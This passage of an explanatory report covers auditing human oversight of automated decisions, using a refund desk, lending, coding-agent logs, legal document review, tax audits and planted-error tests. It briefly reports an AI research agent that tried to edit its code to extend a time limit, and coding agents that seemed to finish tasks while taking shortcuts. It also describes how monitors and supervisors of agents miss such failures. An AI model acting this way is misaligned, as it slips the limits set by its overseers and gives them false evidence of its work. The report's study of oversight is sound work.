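That advice treats overrides mainly as evidence about the model. Using them to judge the staff is harder, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 7,000 score above the cutoff. Staff refuse 200 of these and approve 150 of the 3,000 who score below it. Two years later the lender has these figures:

| | Applicants | Defaults |
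|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff, approved | 6,800 | 272 (4%) |
| Above the cutoff, refused by staff | 200 | unknown |
| Below the cutoff, approved by staff | 150 | 15 (10%) |
| Below the cutoff, refused | 2,850 | unknown |

The staff's overrides defaulted two and a half times as often as ordinary loans, but this doesn't show that the staff have poor judgement, because those 150 people had low scores. The lender would otherwise have refused them, so the overrides paid off if the income from the 135 good loans exceeded the losses on the 15 bad ones. To find out whether the staff were good at picking reliable borrowers from the low scorers, a manager would also need to know how many of the other 2,850 would have defaulted, and the lender never lent to them.

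High-side overrides are worse in this respect because they produce no outcomes. Staff who refused 200 reliable customers would have the same record as staff who refused 200 people on the verge of bankruptcy.

Unlike the refund desk, the lender can find some possible missed errors by waiting for borrowers to stop paying. Both the model and the staff let through 272 loans that later went bad. These loans aren't proof of error, because a sensible loan with a 4% risk of default will sometimes default. The staff might have been able to foresee trouble in some of the 272 files but not in others, and someone would have to read the files as they stood on the day of the decision to find out. The lender still can't identify creditworthy people whom both the model and the staff refused.

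Recorded reasons help an auditor judge some interventions. If an employee wrote that he approved a low-scoring applicant because the applicant had just started a better-paid job, the auditor can check whether the job existed. But if the reason field only contains "manager's discretion", she can't tell whether the employee used local knowledge or did a friend a favour.

### Interruptions and approvals of coding agents

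A coding agent is an AI agent that writes, runs and changes software. Its provider can record when a user stops it and how she responds when it asks for permission. These records can cover far more sessions than any researcher could watch, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic found that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt more often. These users may have learnt to concentrate on the moments that matter. They may also be giving the agent harder work, or using interruptions to stop actions they would previously have refused at a prompt.

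A user may interrupt an agent that has made no mistake, because she has changed her mind or remembered a requirement she forgot to mention. Approval fatigue can also lead her to approve actions without evaluating them, so an approval doesn't show that she judged the action acceptable.

Developers also do much of their supervision at times when there is nothing to interrupt. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. They asked what the developers did before, during and after a run. The answers suggest that an interruption log would miss most of it:

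| Stage | What developers described | Likely trace in an interruption log |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Writing standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | None, if the agent never attempts a forbidden action |
| Planning with the agent | Questioning its plan, splitting the task, writing the crucial code themselves | None, although the conversation may be on file |
| Watching the run | Glancing at the action log, stopping the agent when a run takes too long | A stop, perhaps without a reason |
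| Reviewing the result | Reading changes, running tests, asking for repairs | None, because the run has ended |

The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers had already divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. The short runs in the study of deployed agents mentioned earlier fit this explanation. A low interruption rate may therefore result from careful planning or, just as easily, from developers not checking anything.

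Even when developers noticed a problem during a run, the record of their response could mislead. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, and so stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. In a log, this could look like an interruption followed by an unrelated successful session. An auditor who counted only corrections within a session would miss the rewritten prompt and restart that fixed the problem.

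Developers also reviewed more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that an agent wrote for serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Many took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. If a developer who checks only the plan and one who checks every line both accept the result, their logs would match.

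The study covered 17 heavy users, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews date from July and August 2025, which is a long time ago for coding agents. Even a sample this small shows that these forms of supervision exist and leave little trace, but it can't show how common each practice is.

Scientists also supervise agents after a run has ended. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents do routine research tasks such as running an analysis or producing a plot. The team runs the agents under conditions fixed in advance, without watching them continuously, and then examines the outputs, action records and failures. In some cases an agent seemed to have finished a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A log of interruptions would contain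 none of these discoveries, because the scientists made them after the agent had stopped.

Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users become complacent and failures are harder to notice. If so, interruptions could fall as agents improve both because there are fewer errors to catch and because people catch a smaller share of them.

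Careless approvals may do damage beyond the session in which they happen. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If a company trains its agents on users' responses, an approval clicked without reading is treated as evidence that the action was fine, and the next version of the agent may be more likely to repeat it.

### What the law requires of logs and oversight

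The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the *National Law Review* reported that month.

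Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. The resulting log could list every decision, which an auditor needs. But the article covers events in the system, so a company could comply without recording which cases the supervisor opened or how long she had to decide.

The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. The log must include at least the period of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An auditor can use this to re-check the matches. But if the system failed to recognise a wanted person, there was no match, so the article doesn't require the log to contain the image.

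Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Supervisors who couldn't do these things would probably catch fewer errors, but the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many they catch. Two companies could give their staff the same training and stop button, and staff at one could catch 30% of errors while staff at the other catch 3%. Dhanorkar and colleagues make the related complaint that such frameworks assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice.

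Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the systems' operation, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is enough to re-check most refund decisions but may be too short for loans, because a borrower can take years to default, and by then the lender may have deleted the record of what its staff saw.

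The EDPS comes closer to asking for evidence of missed errors. Its 2025 paper on human oversight lists twelve mistaken assumptions that organisations make, many of which rest on the belief that human operators will inevitably detect anomalies. The list includes the assumptions that operators have the authority to decide, have suitable means to override the system, and know what to do. When one of these is false, operators tend to intervene less. A manager who looks only at override statistics could then conclude that the system is excellent when the supervisor is in fact powerless to intervene.

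The override statistics that the EDPS checklist asks for wouldn't expose that mistake on their own. Its other request, to sample 10% of decisions, is more useful. The sample will reveal missed errors if it includes decisions that nobody overrode and somebody independent judges whether they were right. Staff who check only that each file is complete will just find missing paperwork.

### What an auditable log contains

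None of the records described so far would let an auditor work out why a supervisor missed an error. For that, the log has to start with every decision the system made, and mark which of them reached the supervisor. At the refund desk, a useful log would contain the following:

| Entry | Example from the refund desk | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | All 100,000 refund decisions, with the software version | Which cases she can draw a sample from |
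| Every case shown | The 2,000 claims that appeared on the supervisor's screen, and whether she opened them | Whether an error ever reached her |
| What she saw | The alert, the customer's e-mail and the courier data as they stood at that moment | Whether she could have recognised the error |
| Time available | When the claim appeared, when she opened it and when the payment became final | Whether she had a chance to act |
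| Reason | "Courier confirms loss", entered when she acted | Whether she was right for a good reason |
| Action intended | Pay the customer £30 | What she was trying to achieve |
| Action taken | Claim reopened, then refused again by the software | Whether her intervention worked |

The entries for cases she saw and left alone matter most. Suppose a re-check finds the 700 missed errors, and the log shows that 660 of them never appeared on her screen. The shop should then change its alerts, because more training would not help her catch errors she never saw. If she had opened most of the 700 and let them stand, the shop would need to look at her workload, instructions and willingness to overrule the software.

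The log must preserve what the supervisor saw at the time, because later information makes errors look obvious. If the courier's notice that a parcel was lost arrived the next morning, nobody should fault her for letting the refusal stand the evening before. For an AI agent, the log must also include the steps it took. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments run by The AI Scientist, a research agent, exceeded a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who saw only the final results would have had no reason to object.

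*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines a 38-field record that could serve as a model for recording interventions. Its fields include where an error began, whether any evidence contradicted it, who noticed and what they did. The evidence field distinguishes between information an agent used, information it acknowledged but didn't act on, information it received but never mentioned, and information no agent saw. An auditor could apply the same categories to a human supervisor.

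*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* applied the record to 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the faulty state. Those runs would have looked like successes if the log had recorded only alarms. The distinction between noticing an error and fixing it also applies to a refund desk, but the percentages don't, because an AI model did the annotation and the runs involved teams of agents without human supervisors.

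The last two rows of the table record the same distinction, since the software may overrule the supervisor again or a button may not do what she expected. Similarly, when a driverless car gets stuck, California's new rules require the company to report how long the car stood still, whether the automated system or a remote assistant tried to move it before somebody intervened manually, and what finally got it out of the way.

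A log like this has drawbacks. Requiring a written reason for every case that a supervisor leaves alone would slow her down and probably produce nearly identical entries. The software can record most of the other entries automatically, so the shop could ask for reasons only when she intervenes and for a few randomly chosen cases when she doesn't. A detailed record of what an employee looked at, and for how long, is also workplace surveillance. If she expects her manager to use it against her, she may open cases only so that the log shows she opened them.

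For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't assume that a supervisor reviewed a case just because they opened it. The software can record that a claim was on the screen for 40 seconds, but the supervisor may have spent that time on the phone. The auditor also can't determine from these entries which of the 99,600 untouched decisions were wrong. She can use them as a complete list to sample from and, for each error she finds, to trace where the supervision failed.

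## Re-checking a random sample of cases in which nobody intervened

An auditor can estimate how many errors the supervisor missed in the 99,600 untouched refund decisions by drawing a random sample of them, having somebody judge whether each sampled decision was right, and scaling up the result. She can't make this estimate without checking some of the untouched decisions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for filters that pass some items to reviewers and set the rest aside. However many of the passed items the reviewers label, those labels put no useful limit on how many relevant items the filter set aside.

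### The procedure step by step

At the refund desk, the audit has five steps:

1. List every decision on which the supervisor did not intervene, including those she never saw.
2. Draw a sample in which each decision on the list has a known chance of selection, such as 1,000 out of 99,600.
3. Mix the sampled decisions with the 400 interventions, and give them to a re-checker who can't tell which is which.
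4. Multiply the share of errors in the sample by 99,600 to estimate the number of missed errors.
5. Divide the confirmed catches by the sum of the confirmed catches and the estimated missed errors. This gives the catch rate.

If the list an auditor samples from is incomplete, her estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose again that 660 of the 700 missed errors never appeared on the supervisor's screen. An auditor who samples only from claims that did appear can find only the other 40, so she will estimate the catch rate at about 300 ÷ 340, or 88%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) criticises a similar shortcut in legal document review, where lawyers search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Some firms test only their software and ignore the relevant documents lost in an earlier keyword search or a later human review. If the keyword search, the software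 and the human review find 70%, 80% and 75% of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process finds only 42%.

The re-check must also be blind, so that the re-checker doesn't know what the supervisor decided. Grossman and Cormack compare assessors who know the earlier decision to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up the answer from the questioner's behaviour. The auditor mixes in claims on which the supervisor intervened, because a re-checker who received only untouched claims would know that the supervisor had let them all stand.

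The court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018) shows how to do this. It required parties that used review software to draw 500 documents that the review had marked as relevant, 500 that a person had marked as irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. An expert then judges all 3,000 together without knowing which group each came from. The party scales each group's result up to the group's full size and calculates recall, the legal reviewers' term for the catch rate.

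The re-checker should use everything known by the time of the re-check, including courier data that arrived after the decision, because she is judging whether the refund decision was wrong. Whether the supervisor could have known is a separate question. The auditor should also settle the sampling plan before she sees any results. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees depend on this, and drawing more cases until the figures look good would bias the results.

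### What a sample of 1,000 shows

Suppose the re-checker finds 7 errors among the 1,000 sampled decisions. An error rate of 0.7% means about 697 missed errors, so the catch rate is 300 ÷ 997, or about 30%. But another sample of the same size might have contained 4 errors or 12.

A confidence interval allows for this. For 7 errors in a sample of 1,000, the exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 gives a 95% interval of about 0.28% to 1.44%. If the true error rate were at the lower end, a sample of that size would contain 7 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, the sample would contain 7 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval corresponds to between 281 and 1,431 missed errors and a catch rate between about 17% and 52%.

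This is a wide range, but the intervention log alone allowed anything from 0.3% to 100%. More checks narrow it slowly:

| Untouched decisions checked | Errors found | Missed errors (95% interval) | Catch rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 281 to 1,431 | 17% to 52% |
| 2,400 | 17 | about 410 to 1,130 | 21% to 42% |
| 10,000 | 70 | about 545 to 880 | 25% to 36% |

People often choose a sample size by its margin of error, which is at most 5 percentage points for a random sample of 385 and at most 2 points for one of 2,400. Grossman and Cormack warn that these margins don't apply to recall, where the error can be several times larger. At the refund desk, a sample of 2,400 gives the error rate among untouched decisions to well within 2 points. But the catch rate could still be anywhere from 21% to 42%, because it compares 300 catches with a number of missed errors estimated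 from only 17 in the sample.

The usual textbook approximation, which assumes that estimation errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, is also misleading here. For 7 errors in 1,000, it gives a catch rate between 20% and 62%, which makes the supervisor look better than the sample justifies. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that this method often gives intervals for recall that are too narrow or off-centre. He also showed that the single best estimate can be too high on average. In his example, a search has found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so true recall is 25%. If an auditor checks 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the average estimate over many such audits is 31%.

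### A sample with no errors

When the re-checker finds no errors in the sample, the best single estimate is that the supervisor missed none, which is probably too optimistic. Even with 700 missed errors at the refund desk, a sample of 100 untouched decisions would contain none about half the time. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own work and report only the best estimate have a perverse incentive to check fewer cases, because a smaller sample is more likely to give them a perfect score.

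If an auditor checks n randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. If a share q of all decisions is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large.

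After 1,000 clean checks, the error rate among untouched decisions is therefore below about 0.3%. The supervisor has missed at most about 300 errors, so her catch rate is at least 50%. To show that it is at least 90%, the auditor would have to show that the supervisor missed at most 33 errors, which takes about 9,000 clean checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the number of untouched cases divided by the number of misses the auditor wants to rule out, even if the auditor uses the results of earlier checks to choose each new case.

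*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the rule to work out when people can stop checking an AI model's drafts. In one example, an error that gets through takes up ten hours of work, and finding one takes five minutes on average. Checking is worth the time if at least about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower than this, somebody would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

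### Checking risky cases more often

In a simple random sample, most of the claims an auditor checks are routine and very unlikely to be wrong. If she can tell beforehand which claims are riskier, she can check a larger share of those and correct for the oversampling by weighting each checked claim by one divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose 10,000 of the untouched claims involve a courier that often loses parcels, and these high-risk claims contain 600 of the 700 missed errors. The other 89,600 claims contain the remaining 100. The auditor samples 500 claims at random from each group, so each sampled claim represents 20 claims in the high-risk group or about 179 in the low-risk group. If the re-checker finds 30 errors in the high-risk sample and 1 in the low-risk sample, the estimate is 30 × 20 + 1 × 179, or 779 missed errors.

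The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth. It is about 263 missed errors with a simple random sample of 1,000 cases, and about 171 with 500 checks in each group. The auditor would need nearly 2,400 checks to get the same standard error of 171 from a simple random sample.

Shifting almost all the checks to risky claims makes the estimate less precise. With 900 checks in the high-risk group and 100 in the low-risk group, the standard error rises to about 310, which is worse than with no risk groups at all. Each error found in the low-risk group would then count as 896 errors, so the estimate would depend heavily on whether the re-checker happened to find one.

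Weighting failed earlier for kinds of claim that the supervisor never opened, because nobody had observed any cases to weight. In a re-check, the auditor sets each claim's chance of being sampled and can keep every chance above zero. Her estimate will then be right on average even if she is wrong about which claims are risky, though it will be less precise. But if she leaves out the low-risk claims entirely, she will miss the 100 errors among them.

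### Errors that come in clusters

When a van goes missing, the shop's software may wrongly refuse every claim for the parcels on board. Such clusters of errors don't affect the calculations above as long as the auditor draws individual claims at random from the whole month. They do matter if she saves time by drawing whole batches, such as 20 random hours with 50 claims each. Claims from the same hour tend to be similar, so each extra claim from that hour adds less information than a claim from a different hour.

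Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of cases in a batch and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same batch, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With batches of 50 and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The 1,000 checks then give about as much precision as 290 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 263 to about 489 missed errors.

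Clusters also limit what an audit can show about the future. If all 7 errors in a random sample came from one lost van, the auditor still has a fair estimate of this month's missed errors, but she has learned little about next month's, because there may be no lost vans that month or several.

### When the re-checker makes mistakes

So far the re-checker has always been right. Suppose instead that she recognises 90% of wrong decisions (her sensitivity) and passes 99% of right ones (her specificity). That sounds good enough, but right decisions outnumber wrong ones so heavily that most of the errors she reports will be false alarms. If 0.7% of the untouched decisions are wrong, she will report an error rate of

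0.7% × 90% + 99.3% × 1% = about 1.6%

Scaled up, that is more than 1,600 missed errors instead of 700, so the supervisor appears to catch about 16% of errors instead of 30%.

The Rogan-Gladen formula, which corrected the HIV figures earlier, also works here:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (1.62% − 1%) ÷ 89%, or 0.7%. For a sample of 1,000, the correction makes the estimate less precise, raising the standard error from 263 to about 447 missed errors. If the re-checker reports only 8 errors in 1,000, the formula gives a negative error rate, which an analyst would normally replace with zero.

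The correction also depends heavily on knowing the specificity. If the auditor believes it is 99.5% when it is really 99%, she will estimate about 1,250 missed errors, and if she believes it is 98.5%, she will estimate about 140. Few organisations know how reliable their reviewers are to within half a percentage point. Checking every reported error again, more carefully, is usually a better use of effort. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about 16 reported errors, and removing the false alarms leaves only a smaller problem, the errors that the re-checker passed as correct. The auditor can estimate how many of these there are by having a second person re-check some of the decisions that the re-checker called right, or by planting known errors in the sample.

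Many fields have no agreed right answer to measure the re-checker against. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. Contract lawyers had coded every document as relevant or not. An expert then independently judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. The lawyers had rejected 34% of those 73, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents in the sample that the lawyers had accepted.

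The firm's older process, in which a machine-learning tool proposed documents and the lawyers made the final decision, had a recall of 64.4% by the expert's standard, with an interval from 52.3% to 75.3%. If all 34,409 documents that the tool proposed count as found, whatever the lawyers decided, recall is 97.2%. The lawyers had therefore seen most of the missed documents and judged them irrelevant.

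Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. The result was 0.322 for the expert and the contract lawyers. In earlier studies, it ranged from 0.158 to 0.350 between different professional reviewers, and from 0.602 to 0.806 when the same expert judged the same documents twice.

A supervisor can have a low catch rate because the re-checker applies a different standard. Grossman and Cormack (2021) estimate that an expert who reviewed an entire collection would score about 65% for both recall and precision if a second expert's judgement were the standard. The majority view of three experts might score about 75%. An auditor of content moderation, where much depends on judgement, should have two people re-check some of the same cases and publish how often they disagree. Re-checkers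 should disagree less about refund claims, because whether a parcel arrived is a question of fact.

### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch have marks. An auditor can use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many errors her re-checkers have overlooked.

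Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 10,000 untouched decisions, which contain 70 errors. The first finds 49 errors and the second finds 40, including 28 that the first also found. The first reviewer therefore found 70% of the errors the second found. If she also found 70% of all the errors, the total is 49 ÷ 0.7, or 70. Together the reviewers found 61, so they missed an estimated 9.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first missed as one the first found. But reviewers with the same training and the same files tend to miss the same errors. Suppose neither reviewer notices 20 of the 70 errors, because the courier left the parcel at the wrong address but recorded a delivery, so the file looks normal. Of the other 50, the first reviewer finds 40 and the second finds 35, with 28 in common. The estimate is now 40 × 35 ÷ 28, or 50 errors.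 The reviewers have found 47 between them, so the auditor concludes that 3 are left when there are 23.

The supervisor probably overlooks these errors too, so her catch rate will look better than it is. Reviewers who work from different information, such as the courier's own delivery photographs, are less likely to miss the same errors. False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the first reviewer in the original example had also reported 10 correct decisions as errors, the estimate would have risen from 70 to about 84. Somebody should therefore confirm each reported error before counting it.

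*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a related method for deciding when to stop a document review. Reviewers estimate how many relevant documents nobody has found yet and stop once they have probably found enough. A more cautious version uses the 95% interval instead of the best estimate. Both versions worked well in simulations, but simulations can't show how often human reviewers miss the same kinds of documents.

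### Elusion tests in legal document review

In US litigation, lawyers use re-checks of this kind to test document searches. Each side has to hand over the documents that the other has requested and is entitled to see. The null set is the set of documents that a search or review rejects, and the elusion rate is the share of these that are relevant. Lawyers estimate this rate by re-checking a random sample of the null set.

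In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc*, a dispute over the price of a drug, Judge Johnston (2018) ordered such a test. The drug company planned to search its files with keywords, and offered to discuss further searches only if the other side had reason to think documents were missing. Johnston noted that any search misses some relevant documents and that a random sample would show how many. He required 95% confidence and a 2-point margin of error, and told the company to hand over any relevant documents in the sample. The company had objected to the expense but gave no evidence of it.

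That standard implies a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) says that the more exact figure of 2,399 became an "odd fixation" in the field, and that one rule for ending a review uses that number.

A low elusion rate can still mean many missed documents. *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation*, an April 2013 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, concerned a company that had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. Random samples indicated, with 99% confidence, that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the rejected documents were relevant, compared with between 1.37% and 2.47% of the original collection. The judge considered the number of relevant documents still to be found comparatively modest and refused to make the company start again at a cost of millions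 of dollars.

But the search rejected 15.6 million documents. Taking the middle of each range, about 147,000 of those were relevant, so the keywords missed about 39% of the roughly 374,000 relevant documents in the whole collection. The judge may still have been right about the cost, but an elusion rate of about 1% makes the search sound much more thorough than it was.

The same problem affects agreements that set a maximum elusion rate. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes a protocol for AI review that caps the rate at 3%. At the refund desk, a 3% limit would allow 2,988 missed errors, so a supervisor who caught only 9% of errors would pass. A limit on elusion makes sense only alongside an estimate of the total number of errors.

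Gilbert's chicken order avoids this by using recall as its measure. Under the order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but doesn't prove one, because the content of the missed documents also matters. Missing a single e-mail that fixes prices may make a review inadequate, even if missing a thousand copies of a newsletter might not. At the refund desk, the auditor should likewise record how much money each missed error involved.

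Courts don't always require a test. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, a 2026 case that Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes, LinkedIn chose generative AI to decide which documents were relevant, and the judge refused the plaintiffs' request for elusion estimates. According to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, the plaintiffs had to identify a deficiency before they could see such figures, though this may depend on what the parties had agreed beforehand. But people who receive only the selected documents have little chance of spotting what is missing. Another order in the same district, on 2 July 2026, required a party to produce a sample.

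### Random tax audits

Tax authorities run random checks alongside targeted ones. Most audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) target returns that show signs of unpaid tax. These audits show how much the chosen taxpayers owe but, like an intervention log, they can't show how much everyone else owes. The IRS therefore also audits a random sample of returns to estimate total underpayment and improve how it chooses targets.

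Random audits still miss what the examiners can't recognise. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) compared the IRS's random audits with data from its targeted enforcement. The random audits had missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits count as their owners' income. After correcting for this, they estimated that unreported income was 7% of true income in the bottom half of the income distribution and more than 20% in the top 1%. Sophisticated evasion that the random audits had not detected accounted for 6 percentage points of the top 1%'s figure.

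The random sample was representative of taxpayers, but an examiner with an ordinary tax return and bank records may be unable to discover a foreign account. Investigators who searched for such accounts found evasion that the random audits had missed. Similarly, a refund auditor could follow a random re-check with a targeted search for errors that her re-checker would not recognise, such as claims where the courier's delivery records are false.

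### An audit that concentrated on interventions

Auditors often re-check the interventions instead of the cases in which nobody intervened. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example from AI research. It introduces HiSentinel, a small language model that monitors a coding agent and, before each action, either lets it go ahead, redirects the agent or pauses for human help.

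To collect examples of good and bad moments to intervene for training HiSentinel, the researchers had a larger language model, GPT-5.5, label selected actions from recorded runs of coding agents. Human reviewers then audited the labels in two stages, concentrating on the 2,252 cases where GPT-5.5 had proposed an intervention. They rejected 570 of these proposals (25.3%), mostly because the problem was minor, the agent was already fixing it, or the request for human help came too early. The 25.3% applies to annotations in a dataset and does not measure how often human supervisors intervene needlessly in live work.

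If the reviewers were right, about 75% of the proposed interventions were correct, the same share as at the refund desk. The audit gives no comparable figure for actions that GPT-5.5 wrongly labelled as fine. The reviewers could also see the existing label, and they kept it unless they found clear evidence against it.

The researchers concentrated on interventions because an unnecessary one can derail a run that was going well. Yet their experiments suggest that missed interventions do more harm. Two variants of HiSentinel raised fewer false alarms than the full version but missed more necessary interventions. A coding agent solved 34% and 36% of 50 programming tasks with these variants, compared with 44% with the full version. The researchers explain that an agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, but after a missed intervention the flawed action goes ahead. To estimate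 how many necessary interventions were missed in the training data, reviewers would have to draw a random sample of the actions labelled as fine and judge them without seeing the labels.

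## Planting known errors to see whether supervisors catch them

An auditor who re-checks decisions the supervisor left alone spends most of the time on ones that turn out to be right, and still misses any error they don't recognise. Planting errors in the supervisor's workload and counting how many the supervisor catches avoids both problems, because the auditor made the errors and so already knows they are wrong. However, this only measures the catch rate for planted errors, and supervisors may be better or worse at catching real ones.

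### How to run the test

At the refund desk, the auditor first chooses which types of error to plant, such as refusing a claim for a lost parcel or paying the same claim twice. She creates 100 errors, using fictitious customers or altering correct decisions, and spreads them through the month without telling the supervisor which they are. The shop records whether the supervisor intervenes in time, and withdraws any missed errors before they do harm. This is easy with fictitious customers, but if the auditor has altered a real decision, the shop has to hold back the payment or e-mail until the test is over, so a real customer waits longer.

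The share of planted errors the supervisor catches depends on where they enter the process. Suppose, as before, that 660 of the 700 missed errors never reach her screen. If the auditor puts planted errors straight onto the screen, and they resemble the real ones, she will catch about 88% of them, which measures how well she judges the cases she sees. To measure how well the supervision works as a whole, the auditor has to plant the errors at the point where the software makes its decisions. The alerts will then miss most of them, and she will catch about 30%.

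Planting errors requires fewer cases than re-checking. If the supervisor catches 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate is 21% to 40%. The re-check needed a sample of about 2,400 untouched decisions to get a range that narrow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives an example from DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated security systems. The finalists found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%. They also found 18 real flaws that were previously unknown, but the catch rate for real flaws can't be calculated because the total number is unknown.

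The interval of 21% to 40% assumes 100 separate errors. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested ways of reviewing code with AI on eight planted defects, running each test three times. One method found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24, an apparently significant difference (p = 0.017). But a reviewer that finds a defect once will usually find it again, and when Kwon counted eight cases instead of 24 runs, the p-value rose to 0.0625. For the same reason, showing 20 supervisors the same five planted errors tells us much less about errors in general than about those five.

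The auditor also has to count false interventions and check why the supervisor acted. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) did both for a system in which AI agents write analysis code. The researchers planted 65 defects and added 69 changes without planted defects as controls. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the 65 defects. The reviewer rejected 46 of those 64, citing the planted defect in 44 cases. Of the eight models the researchers tried as the reviewer, the three that caught the most defects also rejected the most controls. Most of those objections were about real weaknesses, so an auditor should examine a rejected control before counting it as a false alarm.

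### Threat images at airports

Airports have the most established version of this test. Security officers who X-ray bags almost never see a real bomb or gun, so there are too few real cases to measure how often they catch one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The weapon exists only on the screen, so a miss does no harm.

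Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require airports to use threat image projection. Under EU rules, officers at many airports must take more training and pass a test before they return to screening if their hit rate, the share of projected threats they catch, falls below a minimum. The hit rate was 88% at the European airport they studied, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% and 90%.

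Officers can recognise some of the projected images as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 images. The sample included extra missed images, and after correcting for this, they found that 34% looked unrealistic in some way. The weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. The problem was more common when the software projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

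This probably inflates the hit rate, but not by much at this airport. Even if officers caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. The more serious worry is that officers may start looking for badly inserted images instead of weapons. Their hit rate could then stay high while they got worse at finding real threats. A realistic image may also be easier to spot than a weapon that somebody has tried hard to conceal.

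A refund auditor can make a similar mistake by planting only claims from customers with no purchase history. The supervisor may learn to recognise the test accounts and catch the planted errors without getting any better at spotting real ones.

### Why people miss errors in automated work

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system instead of independently checking whether it is right. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. An AI gave some participants wrong advice about images with one mix. These participants made more mistakes on those images than people working without the AI, and almost none on the rest. The task was easy, so the bad advice probably misled them.

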